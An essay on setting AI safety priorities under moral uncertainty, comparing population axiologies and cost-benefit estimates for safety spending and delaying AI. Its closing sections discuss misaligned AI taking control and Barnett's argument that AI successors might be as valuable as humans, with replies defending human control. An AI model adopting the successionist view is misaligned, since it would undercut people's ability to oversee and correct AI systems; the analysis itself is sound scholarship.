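# Setting AI priorities under moral uncertainty: which choices hold up across rival views of population ethics

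## The decision, the rival moral views and three tests of robustness

Setting priorities for artificial intelligence means deciding how much to spend on making it safe, how fast to let it advance and which safety work to pay for. People disagree over these choices partly because nobody knows how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and partly because they hold different views on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. Someone who believes that future generations matter as much as the living will accept large sacrifices to lower the risk of human extinction, while someone who believes that only the living count has less reason to and may even want AI to arrive sooner. Many people do not know which of these beliefs is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and it would remain even if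 people knew all the facts.

Suppose a government could delay advanced AI by one year. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, presents both sides of the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). If he is right on both counts, some people whom AI medicine would have saved would die because of the delay, but the delay might also save everyone else.

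The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasizes the harm of waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. He explicitly counts only the interests of people who exist now. On his simplest model, launching at once lengthens their expected lives unless the chance of annihilation is above about 97%. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this reckless, and objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the analysis leaves out future generations and the consent of the people whom a launch would put at risk.

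Companies already make the choice on a small scale. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, AI Futures Project).

### The main population axiologies

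An axiology is a theory of which states of affairs are better than others. A population axiology also compares states of affairs with different numbers of people. Greaves surveys the candidates in *Population axiology*. All of them start from each person's lifetime well-being, usually on a scale where zero marks the level above which a life is worth living.

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives. On the average view, it is that sum divided by the number of people. On a critical-level view, each life adds its well-being minus some fixed level. If that level is 20, adding a person with a well-being of 15 makes the world slightly worse, even though that person's life is worth living.

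Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. In the narrow form, which Greaves calls presentism, only people who exist now count.

Two small worlds show how much these rules can differ. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) compares world A, with four people at well-being 50, and world B, with sixteen people at 25. We also assume that A's four people are alive today and would be among B's sixteen.

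| View | Value of A | Value of B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 400 | B |
| Average | 50 | 25 | A |
| Critical level of 10 | 160 | 240 | B |
| Critical level of 20 | 120 | 80 | A |
| Narrow person-affecting | 200 | 100 | A |

The better option under the critical-level view changes when the critical level passes about 16.7, so two people who hold that view can still disagree about a choice if they set the level differently.

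Many people also hold the asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy life is only slightly good, or not good at all. Adding a person at −30 then lowers the value of the world by 30, while adding a person at +30 raises it by little or nothing. Presentism is not asymmetric in this way, because it gives no weight to any future life, even one of torment.

That is a serious objection to presentism, and Greaves doubts that the view has any serious defenders. In her test case, two possible futures contain equally many people, none of them yet born. Everyone is blissful in one future and in hell in the other. A presentist has to call the two futures equally good. Necessitarianism, a more popular related view, counts only people who will exist whichever option the decision-maker picks. For a choice as large as the pace of AI, the two views count much the same people.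 In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Derek Parfit observes that slight changes in parents' lives before conception lead to different children, and that these effects spread until two policies produce quite different sets of people. Few people in the further future would exist under both policies, so a necessitarian counts mostly the living and the soon-to-be-born.

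Parfit also shows why the person-affecting idea attracts people. He imagines a discovery that lets everyone live for a thousand years but makes them unable to have children. Everyone uses it, and human history ends when they die. If an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, nothing has gone wrong. Parfit thought this conclusion deeply mistaken, given what later generations might achieve over millions of years, but not obviously mistaken.

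### Why no view has won

Each of these axiologies has an implication that most people do not want to accept. The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, world A has a total well-being of 200, so on this view a world of 201 people at well-being 1 would be better.

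The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one person at −10 to world A lowers the average to 38, while adding twelve people at 20 lowers it to 27.5, so the average view favours adding the person who suffers. A critical level of 20 has a similar result, because twelve extra people at 10 subtract 120 from the total value and one extra person at −10 subtracts only 30. Lowering the level makes this problem milder, but then a large enough population just above the level can outweigh any happy one, which is close to the Repugnant Conclusion.

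Person-affecting views face the bliss-or-hell case and a more everyday one. In Parfit's example, Clare can conceive a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait, yet conceiving now is worse for no one, since the first child would otherwise never exist. Defenders also can't say that adding a person always leaves the world as good as before. Greaves gives John Broome's reply that if adding someone at welfare level 5 and adding the same person at level 100 are each as good as adding nobody, they must be as good as each other, which they plainly are not.

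Several philosophers have proved impossibility theorems, each showing that no population axiology can meet all of a short list of conditions that look compelling, such as avoiding both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. These theorems rule out the simple hope that a cleverer theory would escape all these problems. Greaves argues that giving up consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter morally) does not help much, because Gustaf Arrhenius has proved parallel results about what one ought to choose.

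Greaves notes that every impossibility theorem so far includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative of it, and that the total view meets all the other conditions. Accepting these conclusions therefore avoids the conflict in every theorem. Some philosophers do accept them, and argue that the feeling of repugnance comes from biases in how people think about such cases. This gives the total view a stronger claim than a count of objections would suggest. But it asks people to drop the judgement that put many of them off the total view, and Greaves and Ord conclude that an honest inquirer has to be uncertain.

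### Credence, and the trouble with following a favourite theory

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, here the claim that a certain moral theory is correct. For example, someone might have a credence of 40% in the narrow person-affecting view and 60% in a critical-level view. Credences need not be precise. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use exact numbers for convenience and hold that nothing depends on this precision.

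The simplest rule for that person is to act on the theory in which they have the highest credence, a rule called My Favourite Theory. Greaves and Ord raise three objections. When there are many theories, the favourite may have a credence of only 10%, and following the rule can then mean choosing an option that the decision-maker is 90% sure is much worse than an available alternative. The rule also gives no reason to find out what the other theories imply, even a theory with almost as much support. Finally, what the rule recommends depends on how one counts theories.

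The counting problem arises when the person just described, whose favourite is the critical-level view, realises she never settled on a level and splits her 60% evenly between a level of 10 and a level of 20. Each now has 30%, so the person-affecting view leads with 40% and the rule may reverse its recommendation. This can happen even if both levels favour the same option in her case.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair the rule by treating two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a case where their prescriptions differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this divides credence into very small shares. They imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. The repaired rule tells her to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions oppose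 it. The rule works especially badly in population ethics, because critical levels lie on a continuum and any exact level will get almost no credence.

Choosing the option most likely to be right would solve the counting problem, but it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose we have 51% credence in a theory on which one option is slightly wrong, and 49% in a theory on which the alternative is gravely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless to choose the alternative. They prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the average of how strongly each theory favours an option, weighted by credence. Another method is a moral parliament, where delegates represent each theory in proportion to its credence and vote or bargain.

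### What "AI catastrophe" can mean

Discussions of AI catastrophe often conflate several outcomes, so a decision-maker has to establish which one is at issue before applying any method. Everyone might die, with no civilisation after them. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might take control and build its own civilisation, with or without surviving humans. Or humanity might survive in a bad world, such as one under a lasting tyranny.

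For people alive today, dying in an AI takeover is no better than dying in an extinction that leaves nothing behind. On the total view, the difference could be enormous, depending on whether the machines have well-being and whether their lives go well or badly. Some people, whom Häggström calls AI successionists, would welcome the replacement of humans by AIs. Survival in a bad world is even harder to rank. Most people alive today would presumably prefer it to death, but on the total view a long enough future of misery is worse than no future.

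### Two example decisions

The first decision is whether to spend $100 billion on a safety programme that would cut the chance of AI-caused extinction by 0.1 percentage point. The second is whether to delay advanced AI by one year, which would cut extinction risk by 0.5 percentage point while ordinary deaths continue. Both reductions are round numbers chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured how much $100 billion or a year's delay would reduce the risk. Both examples assume that the odds of disaster depend on what developers and societies do, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Extinction here means that everyone dies and no machine civilisation follows.

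The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to the United Nations release in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, according to the UN figures in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024). INED's *All countries*, a more recent table from the French demographic institute, lists 8.3 billion people and a death rate equivalent to about 64 million deaths a year.

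The safety programme therefore prevents 8.2 million deaths among the living in expectation (0.1% of 8.2 billion). The delay prevents 41 million, but 62 million people die during the extra year, some of whom AI medicine would have saved. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it loses only if advanced AI would have prevented fewer than about two thirds of those 62 million deaths. If we also count future people, and a hundred times today's population would live after us if we avoided extinction, then cutting extinction risk by half a percentage point adds another 4.1 billion lives in expectation.

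### Three tests of robustness

A choice that holds up across moral views is often called robust, but the meaning of the word depends on what the views must agree on. The weakest test, agreement on direction, requires that the option does good, ignoring its financial cost, on every view to which the decision-maker gives some credence. Agreement on worth requires that the good exceeds the cost on every such view. Agreement on rank requires that the option is the best available use of the resource on every such view.

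The safety programme does well on direction. Presentists can point to the 8.2 million expected deaths it prevents, and on the total view it also protects the future, provided that future lives would be good on balance. The average view may favour it too, because further generations at today's living standards would, as Greaves and Ord note, raise average wellbeing over all of history. People who accept the asymmetry are the most likely to object, because on that view the miserable lives in a longer future count in full and the happy ones count for little or nothing.

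Worth is a harder test to pass, because $100 billion would do good elsewhere and a presentist counts only the programme's benefits to people alive now. Rank is harder still. MacAskill and colleagues cite figures on which £20 buys enough bed nets to protect eight children from malaria for two years, and someone could think the safety programme well worth its price but still prefer to buy nets. The one-year delay may fail even the test of direction, because a presentist who expects AI medicine to prevent nearly all deaths will think the delay does more harm than good. So the claim that AI safety is robust across moral views might be true of the programme's direction but not its rank, and might not be true of the delay on any of the three tests.

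Moral views can agree on how to rank options for different reasons. Greaves and Ord point out that one can know which act is better while being unsure why, and when the views agree on rank, no method of combining them is needed. But an option that fails the rank test is not necessarily a bad choice. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her three options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third, although neither view ranks it first. Dividing a budget between AI safety and bed nets could be like Susan's third option.

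## What people alive today gain from reducing AI catastrophe risk

We can calculate the safety programme's cost per death prevented without settling whether future people count. Spending $100 billion to prevent 8.2 million expected deaths among people alive today costs about $12,000 per death. The cost per death is higher for a government that counts only its own people. The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage point prevents 340,000 expected American deaths, at about $294,000 each.

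Whether either price is good depends on what else the money could buy, and governments and charitable donors judge that by very different standards.

### What a government would pay to prevent a death

US agencies judge safety rules by the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. On average, one of them would have died, and together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent it. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by measuring how much extra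 workers earn in dangerous jobs.

The programme costs each American $294 and lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 1,000. At the department's figure, that reduction is worth $14,200, or 48 times the cost. The benefit would still be worth more than 20 times the cost if it came ten years after the payment and the government discounted it at 7% a year.

But the value of a statistical life reflects what people would pay for their own safety, and rich people can pay a lot. Someone who wants to help existing people, wherever they live, has cheaper options.

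### What a donor could buy instead

In *Our Top Charities* (2025), the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates what it cost to save a life through each of four programmes between 2022 and 2024. The estimates are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for bed nets. The safety programme costs 2 to 3.5 times as much per life saved.

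The cost gap between the programme and GiveWell's charities widens if we count years of life instead of lives, because the charities mostly save young children. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimates that people would lose an average of 32.5 years each in an extinction, based on a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. On that estimate, the programme costs about $375 per year of life saved. If a child saved from malaria lives another sixty years, GiveWell's charities cost $58 to $92 per year.

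Lewis believed he was the first to estimate the value of preventing extinction on person-affecting views. He assumed a 1% risk spread evenly over the century, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would lower the risk by 1% in relative terms. His average estimate was $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He concluded that reducing the risk was a good buy compared with extra health care in rich countries, but probably not the best. His estimate is much higher than $375 because he assumed that each dollar reduces the risk by much less.

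Lewis also notes that the narrow person-affecting view gives less weight to later catastrophes. If a catastrophe is thirty years away, many people alive today will have died of something else by then, the rest will have fewer years to lose, and anyone born in the meantime does not count. This matters less for malaria prevention, since GiveWell passes on donations to its main fund within six months. But people who survive might go on to have extremely long and happy lives, in which case they would lose far more than 32.5 years each to extinction.

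If a government spent $100 billion on nets, the price per life saved would rise above $4,000 long before the money ran out. At $4,000 per life, the money would have to save 25 million people, which is more than forty years' worth of malaria deaths at the current rate of around 600,000 a year. GiveWell's charities look better than the programme for a donor with a few thousand or a few million dollars, but the ranking is unclear for the full $100 billion.

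### Shulman and Thornley's case

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the best-developed argument that governments should spend heavily on preventing catastrophes even if benefits to future generations don't count. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their risk figures from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, Ord gives a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or 1.85% over the next ten years if the risk is the same in every decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one this decade, roughly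 ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The AI figure contributes most to this total, and Shulman and Thornley call it the most speculative. Ord reached it in 2020 by combining a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that such AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential, which gives a 10% risk. Someone who expects human-level AI much sooner would place more of that risk in this decade. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole 10% would involve at least 5 billion deaths, but humanity could lose its potential without so many people dying, for example by permanently losing control of its future.

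They then estimate the cost of a package of measures for the United States. Most of the money goes toward protecting against pandemics: prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion over the decade. The total comes to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

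They assume that the package would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage point. To defend this figure, they imagine a huge set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. A reduction of that size would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7% leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to them alone therefore justifies the package's cost.

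Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. Their best guess is that risk would fall by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also used the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

This supports the safety programme only indirectly, because the programme would spend ten times as much on AI as their package does, and the risk reduction they assume is for all three dangers combined.

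### Overshooting, and what citizens would pay for others

Longtermists, who give special importance to humanity's long-term future, often argue for preventing catastrophes by pointing to the vast number of people who could live after us. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for even a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe. It might pay researchers large salaries to avoid slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and fund all this by cutting pensions and medical care. They conclude that no democracy could adopt this policy and keep it, because most voters would abandon such a government.

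They also think a democracy would lose little by going no further than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the measures that reduce extinction risk most cheaply are often cheap ways of saving living people too, and each measure achieves less once others are in place. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers that risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

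Some measures still do badly on a test that counts only the safety of living citizens. Refuges in which a small group could survive and rebuild, for example, would save few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should also count citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, which is what they would pay for things that do not benefit them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of the long-term future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. Longtermists can try to persuade people to pay more, and there is some evidence that this could work. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

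### Ord's objection

In comments on the online version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Ord was sympathetic to the aim but doubted that the numbers were good enough. Cost-benefit analysis requires each additional dollar to be worth spending, and if a package passes by a small margin on average, some parts of it probably fail. The case is also weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and Ord thought its government valued a statistical life at around £2 million, about a fifth of the American figure. The same package would then be worth about 1/25 as much to Britain.

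Thornley agreed that a more detailed analysis should assess each measure separately and that speculative estimates are a major problem. But he replied that the headline calculation was pessimistic at every step, and that with more reasonable inputs each measure would plausibly pass a cost-benefit test. He added that smaller countries could form a coalition and share the cost. Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that relying on them undermines the claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough.

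They also disagreed about overshooting. Ord pointed out that someone can hold that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit the sacrifices a government may force on its citizens. He suggested a long-term target of 1% of world output. Thornley replied that a government can't work out from moderate views like this how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars. Cost-benefit analysis does provide a threshold, although officials still need to estimate the risk reduction to compare with it.

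Ord's point about averages also applies to the safety programme, but the programme has a larger margin. Its benefits to Americans are 48 times its cost, so the last part of the budget could achieve far less than the average and still be worth funding. If the 0.1-point estimate is right, even Britain could justify funding the whole programme alone. It would prevent about 68,000 British deaths at roughly $1.5 million each, which is less than £2 million.

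### Jones's model of the best budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Charles Jones (2025) looks for the ideal amount of spending rather than testing a given package. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the mortality risk from AI is at least as large.

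In his model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. They choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

where u is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of their life and β discounts the future. Future generations do not appear. At the best choice, the share of income spent on safety, s, satisfies

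s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million is about 180 years of average American consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

For the full model, Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk over the next ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best budget falls to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 23.2% if the initial risk is 2%. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the original 15.8%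 to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs and no weight on future people. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

These budgets look too high on Jones's own figures, at least in the March 2025 version. He calculates that people would give up 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all of the removable risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs them 158% of a year's GDP and eliminates only two thirds of that risk. The model seems to count all ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. A simpler calculation also suggests the budgets are too high. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per American, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. If we count the full cost, even the first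 dollars return only about 40 cents each, so the best budget in the baseline case is zero.

The conclusion would hold if the initial risk were larger. The first dollars spent pay for themselves once that risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two median answers Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, they return about twice their cost. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

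### How much safety the money has to buy

All these results depend heavily on how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk, and nobody has good evidence about that. We can instead ask how little $100 billion could reduce the risk before each conclusion no longer holds.

To be worth its cost to the US government, the programme would have to cut the risk by about 0.002 percentage point, a fiftieth of the assumed reduction. At that level, preventing each American death costs $14.2 million. To save as many lives per dollar as GiveWell's charities, the programme would have to cut the risk by 0.22 point to match bed nets, or 0.35 point to match vitamin A supplements. Between 0.002 and 0.22 point, it is worth its cost to the government but saves fewer lives per dollar than the charities do.

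The table scales each source's assumption to $100 billion in simple proportion.

| Assumption | Cut in risk from $100 billion (percentage points) | Worth it for the US government? | Beats GiveWell's charities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 0.001 | No | No |
| Lewis | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| Safety programme | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Shulman and Thornley, best guess | 0.125 | Yes | No |

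The comparison is rough because Shulman and Thornley's figures are for a package aimed mostly at pandemics, and their catastrophes need not kill everyone. Jones also bases his value on spending almost 300 times as much, and the first $100 billion could easily do more good per dollar than the trillions that follow. Still, the assumptions differ by a factor of about a hundred, and the least favourable one is enough to reverse the government's verdict.

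Some people are much more optimistic. A table in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost per existing life saved at $375 for preventing an AI catastrophe, $125 to $1,250 for reducing existential risks in general, and $4,500 for global health. But one commenter objected that the figure for existential risks in general came from a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay, which is no evidence that anyone can buy safety at that price. The post also cites a paper on biological risks whose estimates imply a cost of about $104,000 per life.

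Another commenter expected the price to climb steeply as spending grows. The first percentage point of risk reduction might cost $10 billion and the next $100 billion or more. If the safety programme's first $10 billion achieves half of the total reduction, it prevents 4.1 million deaths at about $2,400 each, which is cheaper than any of GiveWell's four charities. The remaining $90 billion prevents the other 4.1 million at about $22,000 each. The US government should still fund both parts, since even the second prevents American deaths at about $530,000 each. A donor who counts only people alive today should fund the first part ahead of bed nets, but not the second. If other funders have already paid for the first part, that donor should buy nets.

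## What each population axiology says about extinction and misaligned AI

If future people would otherwise outnumber today's 8.2 billion by a hundred to one, extinction would prevent 820 billion lives. Whether that is a loss depends on the axiology, and usually on how good those lives would be.

The table uses an invented example to show how much better or worse survival is than extinction on each view. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far, and their well-being will average 20 if everyone alive today lives a normal lifespan. Extinction now would reduce each living person's well-being by 10 units, a total loss of 82 billion units.

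| View | Future people average 15 | Future people average 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +12,382 billion | +20,582 billion |
| Critical level of 10 | +4,182 billion | +12,382 billion |
| Critical level of 20 | −4,018 billion | +4,182 billion |
| Average | −3.6 per person | +5.3 per person |
| Narrow person-affecting | +82 billion | +82 billion |

### Total and critical-level views

*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) surveys what the main axiologies imply about extinction. On the total view, the case for survival is simple, because future people's well-being makes up more than 99% of what is at stake in the example.

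But that case counts only humans, and the total view has to count animals too. Mogensen cites figures that land vertebrates have declined in number by an average of 28% over forty years. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, and there would be far more of them without us, then enough of them could outweigh a flourishing human civilisation. This is the Repugnant Conclusion again, with animals as the huge population. If most wild animals have lives of suffering, their decline instead counts in favour of human survival.

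Some philosophers avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by dividing well-being into higher goods and simple pleasures, and comparing outcomes on the higher goods first. On this version of the total view, good human lives outweigh any number of animal lives with only slight pleasures, and any number of lives that are only slightly bad. The second group could include the nearly 9 billion chickens that American farms raised for meat in 2007, if their lives are bad but not terrible.

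On a critical-level view with a level of 20, survival is better in the example only if future people's welfare averages more than 19.9. The threshold is slightly below 20 because survival also benefits people already alive. Mogensen points out that most animals probably fall below any level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, even if their lives are worth living. The world would then be better with fewer of them, and human destruction of wildlife would hardly count against us. Some defenders of the view set a lower level for animals, but then a large enough number of ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any population of happy humans.

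### Average and variable-value views

Adding people raises the average only if they are better off than the average so far. In the example, survival is better on the average view if future people's average welfare is above about 19.1. Greaves and Ord noted that further generations at today's living standards would probably pass this kind of test.

The comparison changes if the average includes animals, because most creatures that have ever lived were wild animals. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas showed that when the population we can't affect is large enough, the average view works much like a critical-level view, with the critical level equal to that population's average. If wild animals have mostly had lives of suffering, that average could be negative. Human survival could then be an improvement even if future people had lives not worth living, as long as they suffered less than the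 animals did. Parfit described a similar case, in which tyrants make most people miserable and would make any new children slightly less miserable. The average view implies that having those children makes things better, which most philosophers find extremely implausible.

Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. Greaves multiplies a population's average well-being by g(n), a function that rises with the number of people n but levels off. For example, let g(n) be n / (n + 100 billion). If the 100 billion people born so far have an average well-being of 20, their value is 20 × ½ = 10, and adding people is an improvement if they average more than 10. If a trillion people had already lived at that average, new people would need to average more than about 18. So the more people (or animals) have already lived, the closer the view's conclusions are to those of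 the average view.

### Wide person-affecting views and the asymmetry

On a wide person-affecting view, we compare possible people with one another, which explains why Clare should wait for the child who would live longer. Extinction leaves no future people to compare, so on this view the happy lives it prevents give us no reason to avoid it.

Many people who hold person-affecting views also accept the asymmetry, and some critics think this commits them to welcoming extinction, since only the miserable lives in the future would count. Mogensen replies that this argument assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad overall. Suppose Ann lives alone at a well-being of 5. If adding Ben at 1 is neutral, the result is no worse than Ann living alone. Having both at 4 is better than having Ann at 5 and Ben at 1, because total well-being is higher and equally shared. So having both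 at 4 is no worse than Ann living alone at 5. Ann has lost one unit and the only other change is that Ben exists, so adding happy people can cancel out a harm.

But it can also cancel out a benefit. A world where Ann and Ben both live at 5 is no better than one where Ann lives alone at 5. It is better than a world with Ann at 6 and Ben at 1, so this third world is also no better than Ann alone at 5, even though Ann has gained a unit. Someone who accepts this reasoning can't easily say that survival is better than extinction, even if survival benefits the living and everyone who follows has a good life.

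Thomas (2019), in *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term*, avoids the problem by focusing on what we ought to choose and allowing those judgements to be cyclic, so that we ought to choose B over A and C over B, but not C over A. He builds four such theories, two of them wide. He then imagines that humanity will probably have a great future, but has a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a drab future, in which many people have lives that are, on average, barely worth living. People alive today can pay to remove either danger. None of the four theories requires them to pay to prevent extinction, but all four rule out doing nothing, because people could pay to replace the drab future, which contains many bad lives, with the great one.

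In Thomas's case, removing the extinction risk leaves the living worse off. If the safety programme instead leaves them better off overall, and future people have good lives on average, both of his wide theories favour the programme over doing nothing.

### Barnett's argument about AI successors

The safety programme, as defined, prevents an extinction that leaves nothing behind, but after an AI takeover, the AIs might build a civilisation of their own. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that this possibility removes much of the total view's reason to prevent a takeover. The total view counts well-being regardless of who has it, so a takeover makes the long-term future worse only if an AI civilisation would contain less well-being than a human one, and Barnett sees no strong reason to expect that it would.

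He thinks misaligned AIs would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both appear to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it is probably not rare. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. And if satisfying preferences is what matters morally, an AI might matter even if it isn't conscious.

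Barnett also expects the aims of misaligned AIs to be less alien than people often assume. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so he expects their aims to resemble human ones without matching them. Even an AI that wanted only to fill the universe with paperclips, the standard example of misalignment, might enjoy making them, and he doesn't think a human's desire for a luxury watch is much more worthy than its desire for paperclips.

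Barnett points out that few people are total utilitarians, and most would rather preserve wild habitats than fill the land with data centres running happy minds. He expects people who control aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Running costs would mainly determine whether the AIs working for them are conscious, as they would after an AI takeover. He concludes that on the total view, the value of alignment work is unclear and plausibly close to zero. He thinks alignment is clearly valuable for people alive today, because AIs that shared human preferences would try to keep them alive.

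### Replies to Barnett

Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as realistic as comparing them to children. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising its equivalent of profit. It could be conscious, as Barnett says, but nothing about its aims would make its experiences good. One commenter on Barnett's post adds that fear and stress might be useful to intelligent minds at work, and therefore common in an AI civilisation. If the AIs' lives were bad enough, their civilisation would be worse than an empty planet.

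A commenter named Ryan disagrees with Barnett, arguing that the future's value would depend mostly on the minority who set out to create good lives, however selfish everyone else is. They could produce far more well-being from the same computing power than an economy produces as a by-product. Ryan expects thoughtful humans to come closer to his own values than AIs would. Barnett replies that happiness counts equally whether people pursue it selfishly for themselves or create it for others out of kindness. That is true on the total view, but Ryan's point is about the amount of happiness, since ten billion rich humans enjoying themselves would use the universe's resources very inefficiently.

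Another commenter, Rohin, offers a simple model in which there are a million possible values and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humanity gives utilitarianism a weight of one in a thousand, while a misaligned AI with values drawn at random from the million gives it an expected weight of one in a million. Barnett answers that human generations also replace one another's values, and that utilitarianism barely existed as a cultural idea 500 years ago. Rohin replies that he shares much more background with future humans than with AIs. The thousandfold gap depends on the assumption of random values, which Barnett rejects because AIs learn from human writing. But a smaller gap would still support Rohin's argument, and it is hard to see why AIs that humans had failed to align would on average be as close to human values as our own descendants.

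Keeping humans in control also keeps options open. If they later discover that AI lives would be better, they can still hand over the future, whereas a takeover might be permanent. Barnett objects that this helps only if humans would make that choice well, but it doesn't take much confidence in them. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth twice as much as a human future at an average of 25, so that the two are equally good in expectation. Even a 1% chance that humans would find out which is true and act on it makes keeping control worth an extra 102 billion units, more than the 82 billion the living would lose in an extinction.

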